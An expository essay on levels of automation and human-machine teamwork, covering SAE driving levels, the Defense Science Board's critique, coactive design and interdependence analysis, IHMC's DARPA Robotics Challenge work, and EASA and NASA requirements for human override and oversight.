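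The SAE levels combine even more on a single scale. According to Kaliardos, they cover controlling speed, steering, responding to objects and events, providing a fallback when something fails, and judging whether conditions are suitable. Speed, steering and event response each have a normal and a fallback version, and each version may or may not include a check on conditions, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. Separating decisions from actions doubles this to 24. If either a person or a machine could handle each of the 24, there would be 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible arrangements. Most would be absurd, but SAE's six levels still leave out a great deal.

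Level 1 on the SAE scale covers a car that either steers or controls its speed, and level 2 covers a car that does both. Drivers of two level 1 cars can therefore have quite different jobs. Jamieson and Skraaning add that the scale excludes active safety systems such as automatic emergency braking. A car that can keep its distance from the car ahead counts as level 1, but being able to brake by itself for a child in the road does not raise its level.

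### What the Defense Science Board recommended

In July 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the US Department of Defense to abandon the debate over levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and concluded that they did not help much with design. The armed services had been turning Sheridan's levels into roadmaps, treating each level as a harder milestone than the last and assuming that a vehicle would operate at one level for a whole mission. According to the Board, this led engineers to build impressive functions for the machine and neglect what its operators needed. The resulting systems failed badly in situations nobody had planned for, and the services had to add staff to compensate.

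The Board proposed looking at each design in three ways. Designers would ask whose work a capability supports, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of the mission, and how the division of work changes between the start, middle and end of the mission. They would also look for trade-offs, such as a plan that is efficient in expected conditions but hard to revise in unexpected ones.

For example, the Board thought that automating the Predator drone's takeoff and landing could save 30% of its operating costs. Examining each phase of the mission would identify those few minutes as worth automating, which assigning a single level of autonomy to the whole aircraft would not do. The extra data from the Predator also required 30% more analysts, and only 5% of what it collected reached soldiers on the ground. Ranking the aircraft's autonomy would leave out those analysts, who would be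 included in any account of the work people and machines do together.

The Board thought the services underused the automation they already had. It suggested that existing software could let one part-time operator run several small drones, each of which needed two people at the time. It also worried that talk of levels was adding to commanders' fears of machines that nobody controlled.

The Board's case against levels has weaknesses. It reported that wartime demand had pushed many of these systems into service without enough training or support, which could explain much of the extra staffing regardless of the scale the designers had used. The Board also described autonomy as "a continuum" running from complete human control to high-level supervision, which removes the discrete levels but still places autonomy on a single dimension. The advice had some effect. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein,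 2015), a briefing from the Pentagon's autonomy research group, repeated the Board's definition and framework.

### Kaber's review and the replies

Researchers debated levels of automation in 2018, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a review by David Kaber with replies from other specialists. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber listed objections to the levels, including that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. He still wanted to repair them by adding detail about how people respond to each level.

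Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help. They reported that Kaber defended levels as handy and as the best that researchers could offer designers. In their view, a model that predicts badly is not handy, and the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They also described a 2014 workshop at which a software architect from the oil drilling company Schlumberger described how an industry group had spent five or six meetings on the best-known scales, then asked whether anyone present found the concept useful, and nobody did.

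Jamieson and Skraaning had run into the same problem while planning a highly automated nuclear plant. They needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found nothing in the research on levels to help them decide.

Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, summarises several other replies. Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does each task but leave out who else could do it, which matters when people and machines have to cover for each other. Mary Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems. Kaber responded by proposing a smaller role for levels, in which designers would use them at the start to find workable divisions of labour,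 then use other methods for the details and for testing. One of these methods is coactive design, which starts from how person and machine depend on each other.

Mica Endsley and Christopher Wickens defended levels of automation as a way to predict how people will perform. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* explored a range of levels, including intermediate ones meant to keep the operator involved. By 2018 Endsley thought the field needed a broader model, in which the level is one design choice among several. But she kept the central prediction that as automation becomes more extensive and reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information or be able to take over. She calls this the automation conundrum in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*. Wickens defended a similar trade-off,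 using the degree of automation to rank designs.

This defence holds against most of the objections. An experimenter who compares three versions of one task only has to rank those three, and does not need to claim that an aircraft as a whole has a level. An approach to landing has six functions at five different levels, but that does not undermine such a comparison.

A stronger objection to the trade-off is that most of the experiments behind it tested only students. Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues had combined and found that only four included anyone else. In those four, more automation went with better routine performance in one experiment, worse in another, and no clear difference in the other two. These mixed results are a poor basis for predicting how a professional crew will perform, though they do not refute the trade-off.

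### Levels in rules and standards

Levels can give designers some guidance, so the objection that they give none is too strong. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) used them to recommend that a computer may have a high level of authority to choose and carry out actions when a task involves little uncertainty or risk. For tasks with more uncertainty or risk, the computer should at most suggest a preferred option, unless the designers can show how they will prevent problems such as lost vigilance and fading skills. An engineer can follow that advice because it sets a limit for one kind of function and explains why.

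*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) defines levels of driving automation even more exactly, by listing the actions the automation may take at each level. Engineers who disagree about a level can therefore settle the matter by checking its list. For each level, software searches for a strategy that uses only the listed actions and keeps the car safe whatever a modelled driver does. If none exists, the designers can change the list or improve the driver model. The drivers were simulated and the traffic was simple, so the method is far from certifying a real car.

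The SAE levels are useful mainly for telling people in the driver's seat what they have to do, which buyers, insurers and courts also need to know. At level 2, people in that seat must watch the road constantly. At level 3, they can stop watching but must take over when the car signals them to. At level 4, they do not have to watch or take over while the car stays within its limits. The level does not show what those limits are. Waymo's cars were at level 4 both before and after the company began offering freeway rides in late 2025.

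Kaliardos explains that the FAA does not use levels of autonomy when it approves an aircraft design, because its specialists examine possibly hundreds of functions one by one and a category would hide the details they need. Yet the FAA's plans for air taxis sort aircraft into three categories, by whether a person controls the automation directly, supervises it, or waits until it signals that it needs help. Kaliardos points out that the middle category could cover almost anything, including the way pilots fly airliners now.

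An advisory committee on drones went further and appeared to recommend tying pilots' qualifications to similar levels. Levels are least suitable for this kind of rule, because pilots of drones at the same level may need very different training. Two drones would be at the same level if both could fly themselves and called for a person only when something went wrong. One might then need its pilot to choose between two landing sites on a map, while the other might need its pilot to land it by hand in a crosswind.

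## Designing robots for human involvement

Two drones with the same level of autonomy may need different things from their pilots, and a designer has to find out what those are before building the controls. Coactive design starts with this problem, so the designer works out how the person and the machine will depend on each other in a job before deciding what to automate. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) explains the method and describes how a team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) used it in a contest for humanoid robots.

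### How people and machines depend on each other

Johnson and colleagues object that function allocation leaves out the work of fitting the parts of a job together, which they call managing interdependence. Some dependencies are hard, so the job cannot go ahead without help. A robot that can lift up to 50 pounds needs someone to help with a heavier load. Other dependencies are soft, where help is optional but would make the work quicker or more reliable. A robot that usually recognises a coffee mug can manage alone, but will make fewer mistakes if a person can correct it.

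Meeting one dependency often creates another. A blind person relies on a guide dog to avoid obstacles, but the dog doesn't know where its owner wants to go, so the owner has to direct it. Automation creates work for its supervisors in the same way, and a designer who looks for these new dependencies early can plan for them.

### Three requirements

Johnson and colleagues derive three requirements for joint work. Observability means that each party can see the other's status and knowledge of the task. Predictability means that each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means that each can influence the other's actions through orders, suggestions or warnings.

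A hypothetical robot that closes valves on the seabed lacks only observability. It follows a published procedure and obeys every command, but sends back no pictures or readings. After thirty seconds, the operator knows the robot should be on its second turn of the handle but can't tell whether its hand has slipped off. The operator can only trust the robot or stop it without knowing whether anything is wrong.

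Even with perfect video, an operator who cannot predict a robot's next move can react only after it has begun. If the arm swings towards a pipe, it may hit the pipe before the stop command arrives. A careful operator would end up approving every small movement, which could easily take longer than steering by hand.

A robot without directability could show the operator that it has gripped the wrong valve and will start turning it in five seconds, but the operator would be unable to stop it.

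Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide just enough of each quality to support the work, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. The requirements also apply in both directions. For example, a robot arm may misread its user's intention and reach for the wrong cup because it can't observe enough about the user.

A rover from a 2001 thesis by the roboticist Terry Fong met all three requirements with simple equipment. The rover could avoid obstacles, but when it couldn't tell whether it could drive through one, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer. The person could see the obstacle, count on the rover to ask before going on, and change its behaviour with the answer. If no answer came in time, the rover decided for itself.

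### Interdependence analysis

Johnson and colleagues turn these ideas into a procedure called interdependence analysis:

1. Break the job into parts, and list what each part requires, such as sensing, judgement or strength.
2. For each part, consider the robot doing it with the operator helping, then the operator doing it with the robot helping.
3. Rate both parties in each arrangement.
4. Look for parts where the one doing the work is weak, and see whether the other can make up for it.
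5. For each arrangement worth supporting, write down what each party must be able to see, anticipate and direct.
6. Build it, check whether the change has upset anything elsewhere, and revise the table.

The ratings are colours, which have different meanings for the party doing the work and the party helping:

| Colour | Party doing the work | Party helping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Can do it | Can make it quicker |
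| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some ability, but not enough | Can supply what is missing |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The next table uses an invented example. An ROV hangs from an uncrewed ship, and its operator works on shore over a satellite link with a half-second delay. The task is to close a valve on the seabed. In each pair of colours, the first is the rating for the party doing the work and the second is the rating for the helper.

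| Part of the job | Robot does it, operator helps | Operator does it, robot helps | What the interface must show and accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the right valve | Yellow, yellow | Green, green | Show video and the robot's best guess; accept a click on a valve |
| Hold position in the current | Green, red | Orange, orange | Show drift and thruster effort; accept an order to back away |
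| Grip the handle | Yellow, yellow | Yellow, yellow | Show where the hand will go before it moves; accept a correction, a retry or joystick control |
| Check the grip | Red | Yellow, yellow | Show the hand from the side, with the force on the wrist; accept "good" or "let go" |
| Turn the handle | Yellow, yellow | Orange, orange | Show turns and torque; accept a stop or a higher torque limit |
| Confirm that the valve is closed | Yellow, yellow | Yellow, yellow | Show the valve's own indicator beside the turn count; accept "closed" or "try again" |

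Neither the robot nor the operator can do the whole job alone. The robot cannot check its grip, and no operator can hold a vehicle steady in a current when every correction takes effect half a second late. The workable routes switch between the two columns. The grip check is fragile because every later step depends on one person's judgement of a video picture, so the interface adds a side view and a force reading.

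Holding position is green but deserves as much attention. The operator can't help with it, so there is no backup if the robot fails. The engineers should therefore test that software hardest.

Suppose the robot working alone chooses the right valve 95% of the time and grips it properly 80% of the time, and nothing else goes wrong. It then succeeds in 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of attempts. If the operator instead chooses the valve with 99% accuracy, and notices every bad grip so that the robot can try once more, the grip succeeds 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of the time and the overall success rate rises to 0.99 × 0.96, or about 95%. But a retry helps this much only if the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. A bent handle would make both attempts fail, so the interface also lets the operator move the robot's hand directly.

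The ratings will change when the design changes. For example, if the engineers add a sensor that lets the robot check its own grip, the job gets faster, but the operator stops looking at each grip and will know less about the situation when one fails. The team then has to work through the table again.

### IHMC in the DARPA contests

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started its Robotics Challenge after the Fukushima nuclear disaster to develop robots that could work where people could not safely go. In the first stage, in June 2013, teams operated a simulated humanoid called Atlas. It had to walk through mud, over hills and across debris; attach a hose to a spigot and open a valve; and get into a car, drive it and get out. Each team did five versions of each task without knowing the details in advance, and had 30 minutes for each attempt. To encourage autonomy, DARPA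 delayed signals by at least half a second and ranked teams partly on how little data they sent.

IHMC came first with 52 points out of 60, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39. The IHMC team had accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could stay involved. The penalty turned out to be small. On DARPA's measure of data saved, IHMC scored 95, compared with 99 for the runner-up and 77 for the third-place team.

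The hose task shows how the team divided the work between the robot and its operator. The robot had to balance itself because an operator can do little to help with balance at that delay, so the engineers put much of their effort into reliable walking. The robot could not recognise the hose, so the operator dragged a virtual hose onto the sensor picture to show where it was, and corrected the virtual hose's position 34 times over the five runs. Before the arm moved, a virtual arm on the screen showed the planned position and turned red if the real arm couldn't reach it. Operators used an outside view of the robot for 87% of the commands they gave through the main display, because the robot's hand hid the hose from its own camera.

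The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands and moved individual joints for the other 1%. Without joint control, the team would have failed three of the five runs, even though usage statistics would have made it look like an obvious feature to remove.

The most useful evidence comes from the team's early failures in automating gripping and lifting the hose. They recorded a successful attempt and played it back, but this failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it during playback. The engineers then let the operator step through the recording and see each action in advance, but one bad grip still meant abandoning the recording. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. The team ran 50 such scripts during the hose tasks, and half of them needed the operator to intervene. Eight scripts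 failed anyway, and the team recovered from all eight.

Johnson and colleagues say the approach made the system flexible and able to recover from trouble. They say it also saved development time, which mattered because teams had only nine months to prepare. For example, they never built software to recognise the hose, reasoning that it "would never be as reliable as the human". That prediction now looks wrong, since driverless taxis recognise far more varied objects in traffic, but the decision was sensible given the short deadline and the software available in 2013.

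The later stages used a real Atlas. The Trials, in December 2013, had eight tasks and degraded communications, according to Johnson, and the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) came second. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017) describes the 2015 Finals, where the robot fell twice on the first day. On the second day, it completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, earning second place and a million dollars. Only three teams finished every task within the hour, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*.

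A contest result cannot prove that coactive design caused the success. IHMC did not enter a second team using another method, and it was already unusually strong in walking software and simulation before the contest. Its operators practised a great deal, and at the Finals it modified the car to suit the robot. Johnson and colleagues, who invented the method, admit that a creative designer could have devised the same features without it. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* acknowledges that the schedule "limited extensive experimentation".

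Other approaches also did well. According to The Robot Report, the winner of the Finals, from the Korean university KAIST, used software built for a low-bandwidth link, while the third-place team mixed human and robot control much as IHMC did. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* describes a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University that scored 14 of 16 points over two days without falling. The operators in these contests were alert, highly motivated and worked for an hour or less at a time, so the contests provide no evidence on whether such an interface would keep someone attentive through years of uneventful shifts.

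Still, the history of the hose script is a fair, though informal, comparison because the team, robot and task stayed the same while the operator's ability to see and correct the automation increased. It supports the same conclusion as the interdependence table.

### What each design choice costs

Experiments on monitoring and the record of failed takeovers suggest several ways to design for the people involved, all of which cost something.

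A machine should show which mode it is in and what it will do next. IHMC's first fall at the Finals happened on a pile of cinder blocks, when the robot took an aggressive step and nobody had selected the walking configuration meant for such steps. A clear preview might have prevented the fall, but previews take up screen space, and they slow the work if the operator has to check each one. The machine must also plan far enough ahead to show its next action. IHMC's software calculated an arm's position before moving it, whereas a controller that learned by trial and error may choose each movement only a fraction of a second ahead. Engineers would have to add a planner or a simulation to produce a useful preview.

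Handing over control early gives people time to understand what is happening, but an earlier warning relies on a less certain prediction. Suppose a vehicle meets one problem it can't handle in every 100 hours. If it warns the operator ten seconds ahead, it also gives one false alarm in those 100 hours, so half its warnings are real. If it warns a minute ahead, it gives nine false alarms, and only one warning in ten is real. The operator then has enough time to respond, but much less reason to respond quickly because most warnings are false. A vehicle that can slow down or stop while it waits for the operator avoids some of this trade-off.

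Automation can fail obviously, as Bainbridge wanted, and still fail gradually if it gives up its functions one at a time and signals each loss immediately. Airbus flight computers do something like this as they drop from normal law to alternate law and then direct law. But five functions that can each fail independently have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of working and failed, and someone has to test the important ones and teach operators to recognise them. Grouping the combinations into a few fallback modes makes them easier to learn but means switching off some functions that still work.

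Keeping operators in practice means letting them do work that the machine would often do better, or paying for simulator time. IHMC's engineers prepared for the first contest in a simulator, using courses they had deliberately made harder than the expected ones or arranged differently. They made the hose connector larger and heavier, lowered the table, swapped the valve and the standpipe, and made the valve smaller and stiffer. Such practice comes closer to preparing people for unknown faults than repeating a familiar emergency does.

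Designs should also let the operator's involvement vary during a task. IHMC's operator left the robot mostly alone on flat ground and did more on rough terrain, without a major change of mode. The King Air pilots who let Autoland fly, by contrast, had an all-or-nothing choice. But every extra way of sharing the work adds software to test and another method to learn, and it can leave people unsure who is doing what. The interdependence table shows which alternatives are worth adding, which for IHMC included joint control but not manual balancing.

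### What EASA and NASA ask for

In September 2026, EASA (2026) told aviation directors from Asia and the Pacific that it wants AI systems to have a "clear and workable human role", including training, alerting, override and recovery. It warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Regulators should ask whether the role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A design would fail this test if it relied on someone watching attentively for hours and then taking over in seconds.

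EASA sorts AI into levels. At level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information without direct contact with the user, and at level 1 it assists a person. At level 2 it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. Level 2 is very broad, like the FAA's middle category for air taxis, so EASA's questions about the human role will be more useful to designers than the level number.

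EASA is still writing the rules. It proposed general specifications for levels 1 and 2 in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. This is sensible, because a warning that gives an air traffic controller plenty of time may come too late for a pilot near the ground. In June, EASA (2026) released a new draft of its technical guidance that also covers level 3, including operations where the person is remote or not present.

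EASA also wants the amount of evidence to match the risk. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This is reasonable if the output really is checked, but research on complacency suggests that a person who sees hundreds of correct outputs will check the next one less carefully. An applicant who relies on this exemption ought to show how many planted errors the checkers catch.

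NASA's rules are more prescriptive. In its technical requirements for human-rating, NASA (2023) requires that the crew be able to override high-level automation, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. Manual control of the flight path must let the crew choose any path that the spacecraft can fly, not just select from a menu of options generated by the automatic guidance. The Soviet L1 spacecraft's "manual" system would not have met this requirement, because it offered cosmonauts a fixed set of programs. Except after certain failures, the spacecraft's handling must also earn one of the top three ratings on the ten-point scale that test pilots use.

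Because NASA expects people to make mistakes, it requires a spacecraft to survive at least one accidental action by anyone operating it, including people in mission control, even when one of its systems has already failed. NASA also requires automation where people would be too slow. If the launch vehicle is about to fail catastrophically during ascent, the system must start an abort without waiting for the crew, although the crew and people on the ground must also be able to start one.

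Even detailed requirements leave room for argument. A March 2026 report by NASA's inspector general on the landers for the agency's next Moon missions found that NASA and SpaceX disagreed about whether SpaceX's lander met the intent of the manual control requirement (Ars Technica, *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander*, 2026). According to ArcaMax, nobody had yet decided on the manual controls for Blue Origin's lander. An interdependence table would make both sides specify which failures the crew should be able to fly through and what they would need to see and control in each case, though it would not settle such a dispute.

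EASA and NASA both require much of what coactive design recommends, including alerts and a way to override the automation. NASA puts more weight on the crew's power to act, while EASA puts more on whether people can perform their whole role. A lander could have excellent manual controls but leave its crew too out of practice to use them, so designers would do well to meet both sets of requirements.

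### When to take people out

Keeping people involved takes a lot of labor. At the DARPA Finals, IHMC had at least four people in its control room for one robot. People also make mistakes, as when a remote worker told a Waymo car to go through a red light. In Chen and colleagues' building experiment, the robot drilled far more reliably on its own than under novices' manual control, at least in normal conditions.

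A rough formula shows when a person standing by makes a system safer. Let p be the chance that the machine fails on a job, c the chance that the person then prevents the harm, and w the chance that the person causes equal harm by stepping in when the machine was working properly. The person helps only if

p × c > (1 − p) × w

If the machine fails once in 1,000 jobs and the person rescues 70% of the failures, the person must cause harm in fewer than about 7 of every 10,000 jobs the machine would have done correctly to prevent more harm than they cause. If the machine improves to one failure in 100,000, the limit drops to about 7 in a million, and the person's rescue rate will probably fall too. A backup who was valuable in a robot's first year can therefore become a liability later without becoming more careless.

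Removing the person is the better design when the response must be faster than a person can manage, as with Auto GCAS or a launch abort. It is often better for routine work too, if the machine can stop safely when its confidence is low and has done the job often enough for engineers to measure its failures. Waymo's city driving mostly fits that description, though its freeway driving fits less well.

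If a person does only part of the job, the design should not leave them responsible for the rest, as Uber's design did in Tempe. If people can't do a task in the conditions they will face, the designer should automate it properly, change the conditions or not build the system. In the valve example, the operator can't hold the ROV steady over a half-second delay, so a joystick for that task would add cost and a new way to hit the pipe. A command to back away is more useful because the robot can still carry it out when it arrives half a second late.
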